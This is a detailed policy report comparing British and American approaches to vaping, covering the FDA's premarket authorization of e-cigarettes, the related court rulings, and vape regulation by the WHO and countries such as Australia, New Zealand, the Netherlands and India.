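Health bodies can change what people believe about vapes, according to a review of risk messages that Jackson and colleagues cite. It is less certain that correcting smokers' beliefs leads them to switch. ASH's figures give a rough upper limit on what correction could achieve. Of the non-vaping smokers who gave an opinion on relative harm, about 38 percent would be interested in a free vape. If a campaign convinced all of them that vapes are less harmful than cigarettes, and they became as interested as those who already think so, the share would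 rise to 52 percent.

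## Why British and American health authorities took opposite positions

In the late 2010s, British officials urged smokers to switch to e-cigarettes, while American officials talked mostly about teenage vaping and unknown risks. Both governments had access to the same studies, and their scientific advisers agreed on much of what the studies showed.

### Official advice at its furthest apart

When Public Health England endorsed the 95 percent estimate in 2015, it also recommended vapes to smokers who could not or would not quit. Twelve British health organisations supported this advice, according to *Challenging the American Consensus on E-Cigarettes*, from Columbia University's Mailman School of Public Health. By 2018 the agency wanted stop-smoking services to help anyone who chose to quit with a vape, and wanted vapes to stay cheaper than cigarettes. In March 2020 a London mental health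 trust began giving free vape starter packs to all its adult patients who smoked.

At a public expert session on e-cigarettes held by the CDC in October 2015, all five speakers, including the agency's director, concentrated on the dangers. Berridge and colleagues note that none acknowledged vapes might reduce the harm of smoking among the poor and marginalised. In September 2018 the FDA launched a $60 million campaign showing worm-like creatures crawling under teenagers' skin, and that December the Surgeon General declared youth vaping an epidemic. After the lung injuries of 2019, the American Medical Association called for a total ban on vaping products, while Public Health England continued to advise smokers to switch to them.

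American officials did not all agree. In July 2017 the FDA's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, announced a plan based on the continuum of risk, an idea from the harm-reduction camp. But as more teenagers vaped, he said that alternatives to smoking could not come "at the expense of addicting a generation of children".

### Two reviews of the same evidence

In early 2018, each country published a major review of the research within weeks of the other. The National Academies' *Public Health Consequences of E-Cigarettes* (2018) set out 47 conclusions and graded the evidence for each, from "conclusive" down to "no available evidence". "Substantial" evidence meant several supportive findings from good studies, with few or no credible findings against them. "Limited" evidence could be mixed, as long as most of it favored one conclusion. Public Health England's *Evidence review of e-cigarettes and heated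 tobacco products 2018* (2018) made plain statements, followed by advice for researchers and policy makers.

| | National Academies | Public Health England |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers who switch completely | Conclusive evidence of less exposure to many toxicants; substantial evidence of better short-term health | A small fraction of the risks of smoking |
| People who vape and smoke | No available evidence on long-term illness or death | No drop in toxicants in one study; they should stop smoking altogether |
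| Quitting | Limited evidence that vapes help | Vapes have contributed tens of thousands of extra quitters in England |
| Young people | Substantial evidence that vaping increases the risk of ever smoking | Vapers are more likely to try smoking later, but nobody has shown that vaping is the cause |
| Bystanders | Conclusive evidence of more nicotine and particles in indoor air; moderate evidence that exposure is lower than from cigarettes | No identified health risks so far |

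The reviewers were closest on whether switching completely reduces a smoker's exposure to poisons, and furthest apart on teenagers. Amy Fairchild, Ronald Bayer and Ju Sung Lee compared the two reviews in an essay for the *American Journal of Public Health*. According to Mitchell, in *Evaluating evidence of e-cig risks and benefits*, they concluded that the Americans were chiefly concerned with protecting children and bystanders, and the British with people who already smoked. The Americans also treated clinical trials as the best evidence, while the British gave equal weight to trends in the whole population.

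This difference affected how they handled uncertainty about whether vaping helps smokers quit. Public Health England found seven reviews that had pooled studies of the question. Two were favourable, four inconclusive and one unfavourable. Those reviews alone could hardly have made the British reviewers more confident than the Americans, but they also used national survey data. Researchers had estimated from these data that vapes produced 16,000 to 22,000 extra quitters a year in England, or as many as 57,000 on other assumptions.

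The National Academies relied on cohort studies for its conclusions about teenagers. Berridge and colleagues say the American reviewers held that only randomised trials, and not population trends, could conclusively disprove a risk to children. But no ethics committee would let researchers give vapes to teenagers who had never smoked, so under that rule observational studies could establish the risk but no feasible study could disprove it. A government may reasonably demand more proof of safety for children than for adults, but this involves a judgement about which mistake would be worse, which can't be settled by the studies alone.

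The British reviewers were lenient elsewhere too, including on harm to bystanders. Researchers had identified none, but vaping had been common for less than a decade, and they might have missed a small effect on, for example, people with asthma. The British reviewers' position on quitting now has much stronger support from trials. Trends in American youth smoking also count against a large gateway effect, though reviewers in 2018 could not have known how far teenage smoking would fall.

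The reviews differ partly because the two governments asked for different things. The FDA asked the National Academies to assess the health effects of vaping and find gaps in the research. Public Health England commissioned its review to inform policy, so its reviewers gave more policy advice.

Other Americans drew the policy conclusions. Harold Wimmer, head of the American Lung Association, said the report showed that the FDA must use its full authority over e-cigarettes, as The Cancer Letter reported. Mitch Zeller, who ran the FDA's tobacco centre, said that if children who vaped might go on to smoke heavily, the regulator had to "factor that in". Kenneth Warner and Lynn Kozlowski had argued in 2017 that even if vaping created some new young smokers, policy makers should weigh that harm against the much more immediate benefit to adults who quit. The American evidence was therefore compatible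 with a policy like Britain's, but few people with influence in Washington wanted one.

### Nicotine policy before vaping

Berridge and colleagues look for the reasons in how each country had dealt with nicotine before e-cigarettes arrived. Michael Russell's nicotine gum caught on slowly in Britain, and until the late 1980s patients could get it only on a private prescription. But Russell trained Martin Jarvis, Ann McNeill and Peter Hajek, who became some of the country's most influential nicotine researchers. In the late 1990s a new Labour government wanted to narrow the health gap between rich and poor. Jarvis had shown that the poorest smokers were also the most dependent on nicotine, so treating addiction looked like a way to reduce that gap. The government offered poorer smokers a week's free nicotine replacement in 1998 and set up stop-smoking services across the National Health Service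 (NHS) in 1999.

Britain's medicines regulator then changed its view of nicotine. An expert group it set up in 2005 recommended as few restrictions as possible on nicotine replacement, even for pregnant women, people with heart disease and smokers as young as 12. A few years later the regulator approved a nicotine inhalator for people who wanted to replace some or all of their cigarettes, whether or not they meant to give up nicotine. It reasoned that smoking was never safer than nicotine replacement. By the time vapes became popular, British officials had already accepted that long-term nicotine use was better than smoking.

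In January 2010 a British delegation travelled to Washington to explain this approach. It included June Raine from the medicines regulator and Deborah Arnott, the head of ASH. Raine argued that strict rules on medicinal nicotine worked against public health by holding back the development of products safer than cigarettes, but American policy hardly changed.

American experts had moved closer to the British view by the early 2000s. In 2000 a panel of the US Public Health Service called tobacco dependence a chronic condition, and its chair compared long-term nicotine treatment to keeping psychiatric patients on medication for life. In 2001 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government, called harm reduction for tobacco "feasible and justifiable". But the National Cancer Institute published its damning review of light cigarettes that same year, and court cases had recently exposed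 the tobacco companies' lies. American doctors were much more willing to accept years of nicotine use as a treatment to keep patients off cigarettes than as a consumer product, especially one that a cigarette company might sell.

### Children, poor smokers and the people who made policy

American campaigners had a further reason to think first of children. Many voters disliked officials telling adults how to live, so from the 1960s the campaigners built their case around people who had not chosen the risk, namely children and non-smokers who breathed other people's smoke. This worked very well against cigarettes, but vapes offer neither group any benefit. British policy since the late 1990s had centred on poor, heavily addicted smokers, who had a great deal to gain from vapes.

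Drug policy also differed. According to Columbia University's Mailman School of Public Health, Britain decided in 1926 that addiction was an illness that doctors should treat, while the United States refused to let doctors supply addicts with drugs. Britain adopted needle exchange in the late 1980s, whereas American advocates met fierce resistance for years. Some people who had worked on harm reduction for drug users later worked on smoking. Martin Dockrell, for example, had worked on harm reduction in drug use and sexual health before he joined ASH, and then moved to Public Health England, which the government had made responsible for drugs, alcohol and tobacco.

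This explanation fits Australia less well. Australia also had needle exchanges, and British officials had learned from its response to HIV, yet it effectively banned the sale of nicotine vapes without a prescription. Berridge and colleagues reply that Australia's drug specialists rarely worked with its tobacco specialists. If so, the harm reduction tradition mattered less than whether its supporters had jobs in tobacco policy.

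The NHS probably helped as well. Its stop-smoking staff met smokers who had failed to quit with patches and gum, and wanted something else to offer them. The United States had no comparable national network. A policy adopted in London applied throughout England, but American states and cities often acted before the federal government did. Boston restricted vaping at work in 2011, and New York, Los Angeles and Chicago later banned it in many public places.

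The charities closest to each government also gave different advice. ASH opposed this kind of harm reduction in the early 1990s and supported the European ban on snus. It changed course after Clive Bates became director in 1997, and Arnott later won over regulators and medical bodies one by one. Dockrell described a series of mostly private meetings meant to settle disagreements before they became public. In the United States, the most influential group was the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which concentrated on young people.

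The Truth Initiative might have become an American counterpart to ASH. Under Cheryl Healton it employed several prominent researchers who favoured harm reduction, and its 2015 review of e-cigarettes drew heavily on British work. After Healton left, new leaders made preventing youth vaping the priority and removed the earlier messages from its website. Two of its best-known scientists resigned. ASH and the Truth Initiative each reversed its position within a few years of changing leaders, which is hard to explain by national character or a century of drug policy.

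### Other explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that the two governments faced different problems. Vaping was far more common among American teenagers than among British ones, and JUUL's American pods had a much higher nicotine concentration than British law allowed. These differences may be enough to explain why American officials worried more about teenagers than British officials did.

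This largely explains why American officials became so alarmed in 2018. It doesn't explain the original split, because British regulators had endorsed long-term nicotine use by 2010, when hardly any teenager in either country vaped. The two explanations also overlap. From 2016, European rules limited the strength and advertising of vapes in Britain, and probably helped keep teenage vaping low. British officials could then recommend vapes to smokers without much fear of a youth epidemic.

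Britain adopted those rules partly by accident. In June 2013 its government planned to regulate all vapes as medicines, and the European Commission wanted something similar. Vapers campaigned against this, and in October the European Parliament rejected the proposal, so companies could sell vapes that met certain standards as ordinary consumer goods. By 2018 companies had notified the British regulator of more than 32,000 vapes and liquids, but none had put a medically licensed e-cigarette on the market. If the vote had gone the other way, British officials might have had few vapes to recommend.

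Party politics mattered too. Labour and Conservative governments both supported nicotine products, and an advisory team in David Cameron's government, known as the "nudge unit", pressed for light rules on vapes. Cameron, who used to smoke, had tried one. In the United States, many of the firmest opponents of vapes were liberal Democrats, who saw them as a tobacco industry ploy.

Berridge and colleagues list ten factors and compare only three countries, so their method can't show how much each factor contributed. Their account of England also relies on interviews with Arnott, Bates, Dockrell and McNeill, who helped to make the policy and may remember it as more skilful than it was. Two of the Australian authors had supported vaping as a way to quit smoking. Still, the order of events supports their main point. Britain had accepted nicotine as a long-term substitute for smoking, and had appointed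 people who believed in it to official posts, before anyone had good evidence on vaping. Youth vaping then widened the disagreement between Britain and the United States.

### Dissent in Britain and the difference in Scotland

British experts were never unanimous. Martin McKee and Simon Capewell, two public health professors, attacked the 95 percent figure in medical journals and warned that vapes might lead young people to smoke. They wanted smokers to get vapes only as approved medical devices. John Ashton, the president of the Faculty of Public Health, agreed with them, although the Faculty itself signed Public Health England's joint statement in 2015. The British Medical Association did not accept the case for e-cigarettes until 2017.

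The government's chief medical advisers were wary. Sally Davies, then Chief Medical Officer, told MPs in 2019 that vapes were clearly much safer than cigarettes and that she would encourage NHS services to use them. But she worried about unknown long-term effects, and asked why the country should make a new addictive product openly available. Her position was much closer to the American one than Public Health England's was, though an American official who went even as far as she did in recommending vapes to smokers would have been unusual.

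Scotland runs its own health policy and was more cautious than England. After the two consultations that Smith and colleagues studied, the Scottish Parliament passed a law in 2016 that made vape retailers join a public register, as tobacco retailers already did, and let ministers restrict advertising further. England had no such register. But Scottish health bodies also told smokers that vaping was less harmful than smoking, so the two countries differed more over how freely shops should sell vapes than over their advice to smokers.

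### What has changed since 2020

Public Health England closed in 2021, after criticism of its part in the response to COVID-19, but official support for vaping as a way to quit smoking continued. The same year NICE, which writes treatment guidelines for the NHS, recommended that health workers tell interested smokers how to use vapes. Health workers were also to explain that vapes are likely to be substantially less harmful than smoking and that evidence on long-term harm is lacking. The government office that took over tobacco policy later recommended vapes as a first-choice treatment alongside licensed medicines, according to *E-cigarette attitudes and behaviours amongst 15-30-year-olds in the UK*. In 2023 ministers announced free vape starter kits for up to a million smokers in England, along with support to quit.

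By then cheap disposable vapes had become popular with British teenagers, and the government turned to restricting sales:

| Date | Change in Britain |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Ban on the sale of disposable vapes |
| April 2026 | Tobacco and Vapes Act becomes law |
| 1 October 2026 | Duty of £2.20 on every 10 ml of vaping liquid |
| 29 October 2026 | New limits on the sale and promotion of vapes |
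| 1 January 2027 | Ban on tobacco sales to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009 |

The last measure applies to tobacco but not to vapes, so Britain plans to phase out the legal sale of cigarettes a generation at a time while still letting adults buy nicotine in other forms. The abstinence camp wants to end the sale of both. The Act also gives ministers powers over flavours and packaging, and how they use those powers will matter a great deal to smokers who dislike tobacco-flavoured vapes.

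The new duty could discourage switching, so the government announced a rise in cigarette duty of £2.20 per 100 cigarettes to go with it. Someone who smokes 20 a day gets through 140 a week and would pay about £3.08 more. A vaper pays the same amount on 14 ml of liquid:

£3.08 ÷ £2.20 per 10 ml = 14 ml

Before sales tax, the two changes make switching more attractive for a 20-a-day smoker who would use less than 14 ml of liquid a week, and less attractive for one who would use more. Lighter smokers have a lower threshold, such as 7 ml for someone who smokes ten a day.

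The official advice has changed much less than the law. Chris Whitty, who succeeded Davies as Chief Medical Officer, has told smokers that vaping is much safer than smoking and has told everyone else not to vape. The NHS gives smokers similar advice, though many remain unconvinced. When youth vaping rose, officials tried to keep vapes away from children but continued to offer them to smokers, which suggests that British support for vapes did not depend entirely on low youth vaping.

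The US government closed the CDC's Office on Smoking and Health in 2025 during mass layoffs at the health department. The office had warned young people about vaping, paid for advertisements urging smokers to quit, and helped fund telephone quitlines. Its closure was therefore a loss to smokers as well as a setback for opponents of vapes, and it did not show that the government had come to favour harm reduction. The FDA meanwhile became more willing to let companies sell vapes, and in July 2025 it authorised JUUL, which it had tried to take off the market three years earlier.

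British and American advice on vaping could fairly be called opposite in 2018, but the two countries' policies as a whole no longer are. Britain has become stricter about sales, and the United States somewhat more permissive. They still differ on whether health services should encourage smokers to vape. An English stop-smoking adviser can recommend a vape and may be able to supply one free. The FDA authorises some vapes for sale to adults, but does not approve them as a way to quit smoking.

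## How the US Food and Drug Administration has approved and refused e-cigarettes

Under the 2009 Tobacco Control Act, a company needs the FDA's permission, called premarket authorization, before it can sell a new tobacco product in the United States. By May 2026 the FDA had authorized 45 e-cigarette products and refused more than a million, while shops across the country sold many others without authorization.

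### What a company has to prove

Under the Act, the FDA must refuse a new product unless the company shows that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". In *Drip More LLC v. U.S. Food & Drug Administration* (Huie, 2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, explains that the agency must consider the whole population, weighing the chance that a product will lead tobacco users to stop against the chance that it will lead other people to start. A vape doesn't have to be safe to pass this test, and one that helps smokers quit can still fail if it attracts enough teenagers.

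The company has the burden of proof, so the FDA refuses an e-cigarette when the evidence is weak, without having to show that it does more harm than good. For new products, the law therefore follows the abstinence camp's precautionary principle.

An application must include full reports of all investigations into the product's health risks and into whether it is less risky than other tobacco products. It must also list the ingredients, describe how the company makes the product, and include samples and proposed labels. The FDA must base its decision on "well-controlled investigations" or other valid scientific evidence.

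Cigarettes that were on the American market by 15 February 2007 are exempt from this review, because the Act counts only later products as new. Congress could hardly have taken tens of millions of smokers' usual brands off the shelves until the FDA had reviewed them. But the best-selling cigarettes therefore never had to pass a test that almost every e-cigarette faces, and supporters of switching smokers to e-cigarettes regard this as the system's basic flaw.

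### Millions of applications

The Act did not at first cover e-cigarettes, but it let the FDA add products by regulation, and the agency added e-cigarettes in 2016. From that August, it was illegal to sell a new e-cigarette without authorization, and hardly any on sale were authorized. The FDA delayed enforcement while companies prepared their applications, and eventually set a deadline of September 2020 for submitting them.

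Companies applied to sell more than six million products. Each flavour and nicotine strength counts as a separate product, so one small firm could file for dozens. Drip More filed for 64 liquids under the brand Candy King, including Strawberry Bubblegum and Peachy Rings. Manufacturers later told the Fifth Circuit (2026), the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, that the FDA had refused over 1.2 million flavoured products.

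The FDA had granted 45 authorisations from six million applications, or about one in 130,000. That rate is a poor measure of how hard it is for a well-prepared company to win authorisation, because so many applications lacked the evidence the FDA wanted. Most of the authorised products are tobacco-flavoured. The agency reasoned that many smokers want that flavour but few teenagers do.

### The comparison with tobacco flavour

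Sweet flavours attract more teenagers than tobacco flavour does, so for flavours other than tobacco the FDA also required companies to show that their products helped more smokers switch or cut down than tobacco-flavoured ones did. Lawyers call this the comparative efficacy standard. Companies could use a randomised trial comparing the two or a study that followed smokers over time. The FDA said it would consider other evidence if it was strong enough.

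Drip More had no such comparison. It offered a marketing plan, contracts restricting its retailers, sales data and a one-off customer survey. The FDA found that the key evidence was missing, so it refused all 64 products in October 2021 without assessing the rest of the applications.

By July 2025 the FDA had authorised six menthol vapes from NJOY and JUUL, after each company showed that its menthol vapes helped more smokers than its tobacco-flavoured ones.

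The FDA refused JUUL's products in June 2022, mainly because it found the company's toxicology data insufficient and contradictory, including on whether harmful chemicals could leach from the pods. A court suspended the order within a day. The agency then put its decision on hold, withdrew it in 2024 and authorised JUUL's tobacco and menthol pods in 2025, by which time teenagers had moved on to other brands.

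Companies whose flavoured e-cigarettes the FDA refused complained that it had changed the rules after they applied. Its earlier guidance had suggested that they would probably not need new long-term studies. The agency had also called marketing plans "critical" but then did not review them, for "efficiency", according to *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, a summary of the leading case by the law firm Carlton Fields. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit agreed with the companies and accused the agency of sending them "on a wild goose chase", according to Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours access to vapes.

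The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that decision in April 2025. It held that the FDA had not unlawfully changed its position on the evidence it required, and that the Act itself calls for comparisons between products. The justices did not decide whether the agency should have consulted the public before adopting the comparison as a general requirement.

### The market outside the law

Many companies sold vapes without authorization, which limited the effect of the FDA's refusals. In 2020 the agency prioritized enforcement against flavoured pods like JUUL's, and teenagers moved to disposable vapes, such as Elf Bar, in the same flavours. The FDA cites this shift as evidence that flavours attract teenagers, but it also shows that sellers could easily get round a policy aimed at one type of device.

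In early 2025 Altria estimated that flavoured disposables, most of them illegal, had more than 60 percent of the American e-cigarette market. Altria owns NJOY, an authorised brand that loses sales to them, so it has a reason to emphasise the problem. But surveys of teenagers also suggest a large illegal trade. In 2025 almost two thirds of young American vapers had used Geek Bar, a Chinese brand with no authorisation.

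### Fruit flavours with an age lock

In draft guidance published in March 2026, the FDA kept the comparison with tobacco flavour and warned that fruit and dessert flavours would face "a high evidentiary burden". On 5 May, the FDA (2026) authorised its first fruit flavours, mango and blueberry pods from Glas, a small Los Angeles company, without requiring them to outperform tobacco flavour. It also authorised two menthol pods from Glas.

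The agency relied on a lock that requires buyers to verify their age with a government-issued ID and pair the vape with a smartphone. The vape stops working when it is away from the phone, and the app runs random biometric checks on the user. In the company's tests, most adults could set up the system, while teenagers and young adults could not.

A six-page FDA memo appeared more than a month later. According to ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026), smokers who tried Glas vapes in a three-month study were much more likely to switch completely, but there were no "statistically significant differences" between mango or blueberry and tobacco flavour. The memo did not give the number of smokers in the study. The equivalent document for JUUL's menthol pods ran to more than 90 pages and drew on research involving 50,000 people.

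A result like this doesn't show that the flavours work equally well. If 20 percent of smokers switched with tobacco flavour and 24 percent with mango, in groups of 500 each, the gap could easily be due to chance. A study would need about 1,700 smokers in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Without knowing how many smokers Glas studied, nobody can tell whether fruit flavours added nothing or the study was too small to detect a benefit.

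According to the memo, ABC News reported, Glas did not need to prove an extra benefit for adults because the lock made teenage use unlikely. This fits the purpose of the comparison, in which the extra benefit to smokers was meant to outweigh the extra risk to teenagers. It also explains why the FDA treated Glas differently from Drip More, whose restrictions applied at the shop rather than in the vape. But the reasoning depends on the lock working outside a test, where an older brother might unlock the vape for a teenager. The FDA ordered Glas to measure and report how well its precautions work.

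The FDA had initially rejected Glas's 2021 application. In February 2026 its scientists approved several flavours, but a senior official who reported to Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, blocked them. The American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network responded to the eventual authorization in *FDA's Authorization of New Flavored E-Cigarette Products Threatens Progress* (2026), arguing that the new flavours clearly failed the public health test. Ten Democratic senators demanded an explanation.

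### Sales before review

On 8 May the FDA went further, issuing guidance that it would generally not give priority to action against a vape or nicotine pouch if the company's application had passed the first checks and was awaiting a decision, subject to some other conditions. National Law Review's *FDA's New ENDS and Nicotine Pouch Enforcement Guidance* (2026) points out that the guidance did not make such products legal.

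Two staff members told the Associated Press that some of the officials who enforce the rules learned of the change only the night before. *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the agency had skipped the usual public comment period, and that industry lobbyists close to the White House had complained about Makary for months. Makary resigned within days. Mitch Zeller, who ran the FDA's tobacco centre until 2022, asked whether the real experts had opposed the policy and "were ordered to do it anyway".

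FDA leaders had overruled the agency's scientists before, to block products rather than authorise them. Filter reported in 2022 that the agency's science office had wanted to authorise menthol vapes and that its superiors had refused. Political pressure for looser rules is more visible in 2026, but supporters of switching can fairly say that scientists were sometimes overruled under the stricter policy too.

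The May guidance weakens the Act's requirement that proof come before sale. It also gives companies with weak evidence more reason to want a slow review, since they may be able to sell their products until the FDA refuses them. Previously, they gained from a slow review only if they were willing to risk enforcement.

On 14 July, paediatricians, health groups and parents sued the FDA in a federal court in Maryland. They argued that the guidance let companies avoid the review Congress had required and would harm young people, according to Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*. The maker of Naked 100, a brand of flavoured liquid, later asked to join the case on the FDA's side because it could have to stop selling its products if the court struck down the guidance.

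In June the FDA proposed a rule to help it stop illegal imports by making foreign products easier to identify. But on 30 June the Fifth Circuit struck down an FDA fine against a shop that had sold unauthorised products. Dickos (2026), in *Barn-Burned*, calls the ruling the most severe blow yet to the FDA's power to impose fines. The court relied on the constitutional right to a jury trial, so the agency may find it harder to punish shops that sell illegal vapes.

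### Two appeals courts disagree

In August, two appeals courts decided a question that the Supreme Court had left open, which was whether the FDA could require the comparison with tobacco flavour without first making a formal rule. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before the rule takes effect. The FDA had never done this for the comparison. It said it had worked out the requirement while deciding individual applications, which the law often allows.

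The Ninth Circuit accepted this on 10 August and upheld the refusal of Drip More's liquids. Nine days later, the Fifth Circuit ruled the opposite way in a case brought by the liquid maker NicQuid and others. It found that the requirement bound the FDA's reviewers, applied to an unlimited number of future companies and amounted in practice to a ban. The judges thought it implausible that more than a million refusals all rested on essentially the same facts, and concluded that reviewers were working through a checklist.

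The Fifth Circuit's view of how the FDA refused applications is persuasive, because a reviewer who stops reading after finding that one study is missing is applying a rule. But the same court had held in June that the standard was "a balancing test, not a ban" under the Tobacco Control Act. Tobacco Law Blog's *Fifth Circuit Finds FDA's Flavored ENDS PMTA Standard Requires Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026) explains that the June case concerned a different legal requirement, so both rulings can stand.

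In August the court cancelled the refusals in seven cases and sent the applications back to the FDA. It did not authorise any product or say that the comparison was unreasonable, as *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces APA Limits on Informal Adjudication* (2026) acknowledges on Continuum of Risk, a blog by the winning companies' lawyers. NicQuid had already dropped its claims about fruit, candy and dessert flavours after the Supreme Court's ruling and was fighting mainly over menthol.

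NicQuid is based outside the Fifth Circuit's territory but got its case heard there by suing together with a Texas vape shop. In a separate case in 2025, the Supreme Court held that retailers can challenge the FDA's refusals, but left open whether a company from elsewhere can join them in their local court. The Fifth Circuit decided that it can. If this remains possible, companies can take their cases to the court that has been most sympathetic to them, and the Fifth Circuit may overturn a refusal that would stand in California.

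### Juul2 and the promise of reform

On 28 August the FDA authorised Juul2, the first new version of the device since JUUL's launch more than a decade earlier. It comes with tobacco and menthol pods and has an age lock that users can choose whether to turn on. The company said it would also seek authorisation for other flavours aimed at adults, according to CBS News' *Juul can sell updated e-cigarette with age-verification system, FDA says*. Because the lock is optional, it is a much weaker reason to allow flavours like those JUUL withdrew in 2019 back on the market than the compulsory lock on Glas's device.

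In September NJOY and another Altria subsidiary, which makes nicotine pouches, sued the FDA in Texas over its slow reviews. The Act gives the agency 180 days to decide. Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule* reported that a subsidiary of R.J. Reynolds had asked to join the suit, and that the companies complained that illegal Chinese products were flooding the market while theirs waited.

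The FDA (2026) announced on 28 September that it would consider replacing its rule on applications. It cited the lawsuit, the pace at which new products appear and the "widespread development of an illicit and unregulated market". It promised to consult the public and said it would keep applying the existing test in the meantime. The Act sets that test, so the agency can change how companies meet it but cannot change the test itself without Congress.

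### What the system cost and what it prevented

The 180-day limit has meant little in practice:

| Company | Applied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Drip More | September 2020 | Refused after 400 days |
| NicQuid | 2020 | Refused in May 2024; refusal cancelled in August 2026 |
| JUUL | 2020 | Refused in June 2022; authorised in July 2025 |
| Glas | 2021 | First rejected, then authorised in May 2026 |

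The FDA received millions of applications at about the same time, so some delay was unavoidable. But strict review combined with weak enforcement favoured companies that ignored the law, because they could sell fruit-flavoured disposables at once while companies that obeyed it had to wait for years.

The system also favours large companies. A firm the size of Altria can pay for a trial with thousands of smokers, but a small maker of e-liquids usually can't. The abstinence camp has always distrusted cigarette companies, yet the strict evidence it wants gives those companies an advantage over independent firms. The system also helps cigarette sales, because smokers who can't find a legal vape they like can easily buy cigarettes instead.

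Supporters of switching emphasize that last point most. Reason argues that the FDA imposes burdens on vapes that cigarettes don't face, and that fear of underage use should not override the interests of adults who want a safer product. Cliff Douglas, the former head of tobacco control at the American Cancer Society, told the New York conference in September that reform could be a "welcome correction" if it gave products with good scientific support a quicker and more predictable route to market, 2Firsts reported. That would be a smaller change than allowing products to be sold while they await a decision.

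Opponents of vapes blame the illegal market on poor enforcement. Congress found that nearly all tobacco users start before they are old enough to buy tobacco, and opponents believe the FDA's test addresses that problem as Congress intended. They argue that loosening restrictions because so many illegal products are on sale would encourage companies to break the rules.

The refusals kept Candy King and many similar products from gaining the legal status that would have let them into national chains and protected them from seizure. They also kept the biggest companies, which have the most money for advertising, from lawfully launching new sweet flavours. Teenage vaping fell by about three quarters between 2019 and 2025, but the refusals contributed little to that decline, since nearly nine in ten of the teenagers who still vaped used flavours other than tobacco, and the FDA had authorised only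 a few products in such flavours, all menthol.

It is also unclear how many smokers the refusals kept from switching. Anyone who wanted a fruit-flavoured vape could usually find an illegal one, so the refusals pushed smokers towards uninspected products more than they deprived them of flavours. If Glas's lock keeps teenagers out in ordinary use, the FDA could allow more flavours without having to choose between smokers' interests and children's. But smokers may still prefer disposables, which, unlike the locked vape, need no identity check or smartphone, unless the government can get them off the shelves.

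## The World Health Organization and policy in other countries

The United States lets companies sell vapes once the FDA has authorised them, but many governments ban sales entirely. According to WHO figures quoted in Glantz (2025), *New WHO report details progress and problems in global tobacco control*, 42 countries with 2.7 billion people, about a third of the world's population, banned the sale of e-cigarettes in 2024. Another 91 countries, with 3.7 billion people, regulated them in some way. The combined total of 133 countries was up from 122 in 2022, according to PAHO's *Tobacco control efforts protect 6.1 billion people*. The 91 countries have little in common, because WHO includes any government that has even partly adopted a single measure.

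### Four kinds of policy

| Policy | Example | What adults can legally buy |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy supply | Australia | A month's supply at a time, in tobacco, mint or menthol flavour |
| Consumer sale, with official encouragement to switch | New Zealand | Regulated vapes from ordinary and specialist shops |
| Consumer sale, with limits on flavours or disposables | Netherlands | Tobacco-flavoured vapes |
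| Prohibition | India | Nothing |

These policies overlap somewhat. New Zealand tells smokers that switching to vapes will help them, but it restricts flavours in ordinary shops and banned disposable vapes in June 2025.

The Netherlands has gone further than European law requires. The EU's Tobacco Products Directive limits the strength and advertising of vapes but leaves flavours to national governments. The Dutch have banned nicotine pouches and all vape flavours except tobacco. *COP11 outcome* (2025), by the French anti-smoking group Génération Sans Tabac, presents this policy as a model for other countries. Several other EU countries have banned disposable vapes.

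The EU has been preparing to revise its directive, and its governments disagree about how strict to be. In November 2025 their representatives could not at first agree on a joint position for the tobacco treaty's conference in Geneva. According to the Council of the EU's *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC)* (2025), negotiators resolved this by replacing support for "strong regulation or restriction" of new nicotine products with support for "comprehensive regulatory measures", partly to avoid prejudging the revision. The argument continued into 2026, when Génération Sans Tabac's *Australia* (2026) used Australian figures to dispute claims that stricter vaping rules would lead to more smoking.

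India banned the manufacture, import, sale and advertising of e-cigarettes in 2019, with up to a year in prison for a first offence. The government acted before many Indians vaped, so there were few users to object. But cigarettes, hand-rolled bidis and chewing tobacco stayed on sale in a country with more than 250 million tobacco users. WHO later gave an award to the health minister who had led the ban, a decision GSTHR (2025) criticises.

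### Australia and New Zealand

Australia had required a prescription for nicotine vapes since 2021, though many shops ignored the law. In 2024 it restricted the sale of all vapes to pharmacies. Adults can now buy the weaker ones without a prescription after consulting a pharmacist, according to Clearing the Air's *Australian Senate committee calls for wider legal vape sales* (2026), from an outlet that favours harm reduction. The 2025 figures in this table come from Xinhua's *Australian smoking rate fell to new low in 2025* (2026), and most of the earlier ones from AIHW's *National Drug Strategy Household Survey*, the government survey on which both rely:

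| Australians aged 14 and over | 2019 | 2022–23 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke daily | 11.0% | 8.3% | 5.6% |
| Vape | 2.5% | 7.0% | 6% |
| Smokers who recently used illicit tobacco | 10% | 16.7% | 34% |

Smoking fell by 2.7 percentage points in each period, though the second was shorter. Vaping nearly tripled in the first period, as one would expect if smokers were switching, but fell slightly in the second. Neither the rise in vaping nor the later pharmacy law readily explains both falls on its own.

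Young people vaped less after the law changed. Chapman's *Australian smoking and vaping rates fall yet again* (2026) reports that between 2022–23 and 2025 the share who vaped fell from 9.7 to 6.4 percent among 14- to 17-year-olds and from 20.6 to 14.0 percent among 18- to 24-year-olds. They did not take up cigarettes instead, though some opponents of the law had predicted they would. The share of the older group who had never smoked rose from 83.4 to 90.0 percent, according to Quit's *90% of young people have never smoked* (2026).

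There are two reasons to be cautious about the survey. A different company conducted it in 2025, which may have affected the results, as the University of Sydney points out in *New data shows just 5.6 percent of Australians now smoke daily* (2026). Sewage tests also show that Australia's nicotine consumption rose by almost 40 percent between 2017 and 2025 while its population grew by 14 percent, so consumption per person rose by a little over a fifth.

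Chapman's explanation is that fewer people are each taking more nicotine, helped by stronger liquids and disposables that last for thousands of puffs. He doubts that many smokers lied in the survey, since nobody prosecutes people for buying illegal cigarettes for themselves. His explanation is plausible, and sewage tests can't show whether nicotine came from a cigarette, vape, pouch or patch. But more nicotine per person is an awkward result for a policy meant to reduce addiction, even if fewer people smoke.

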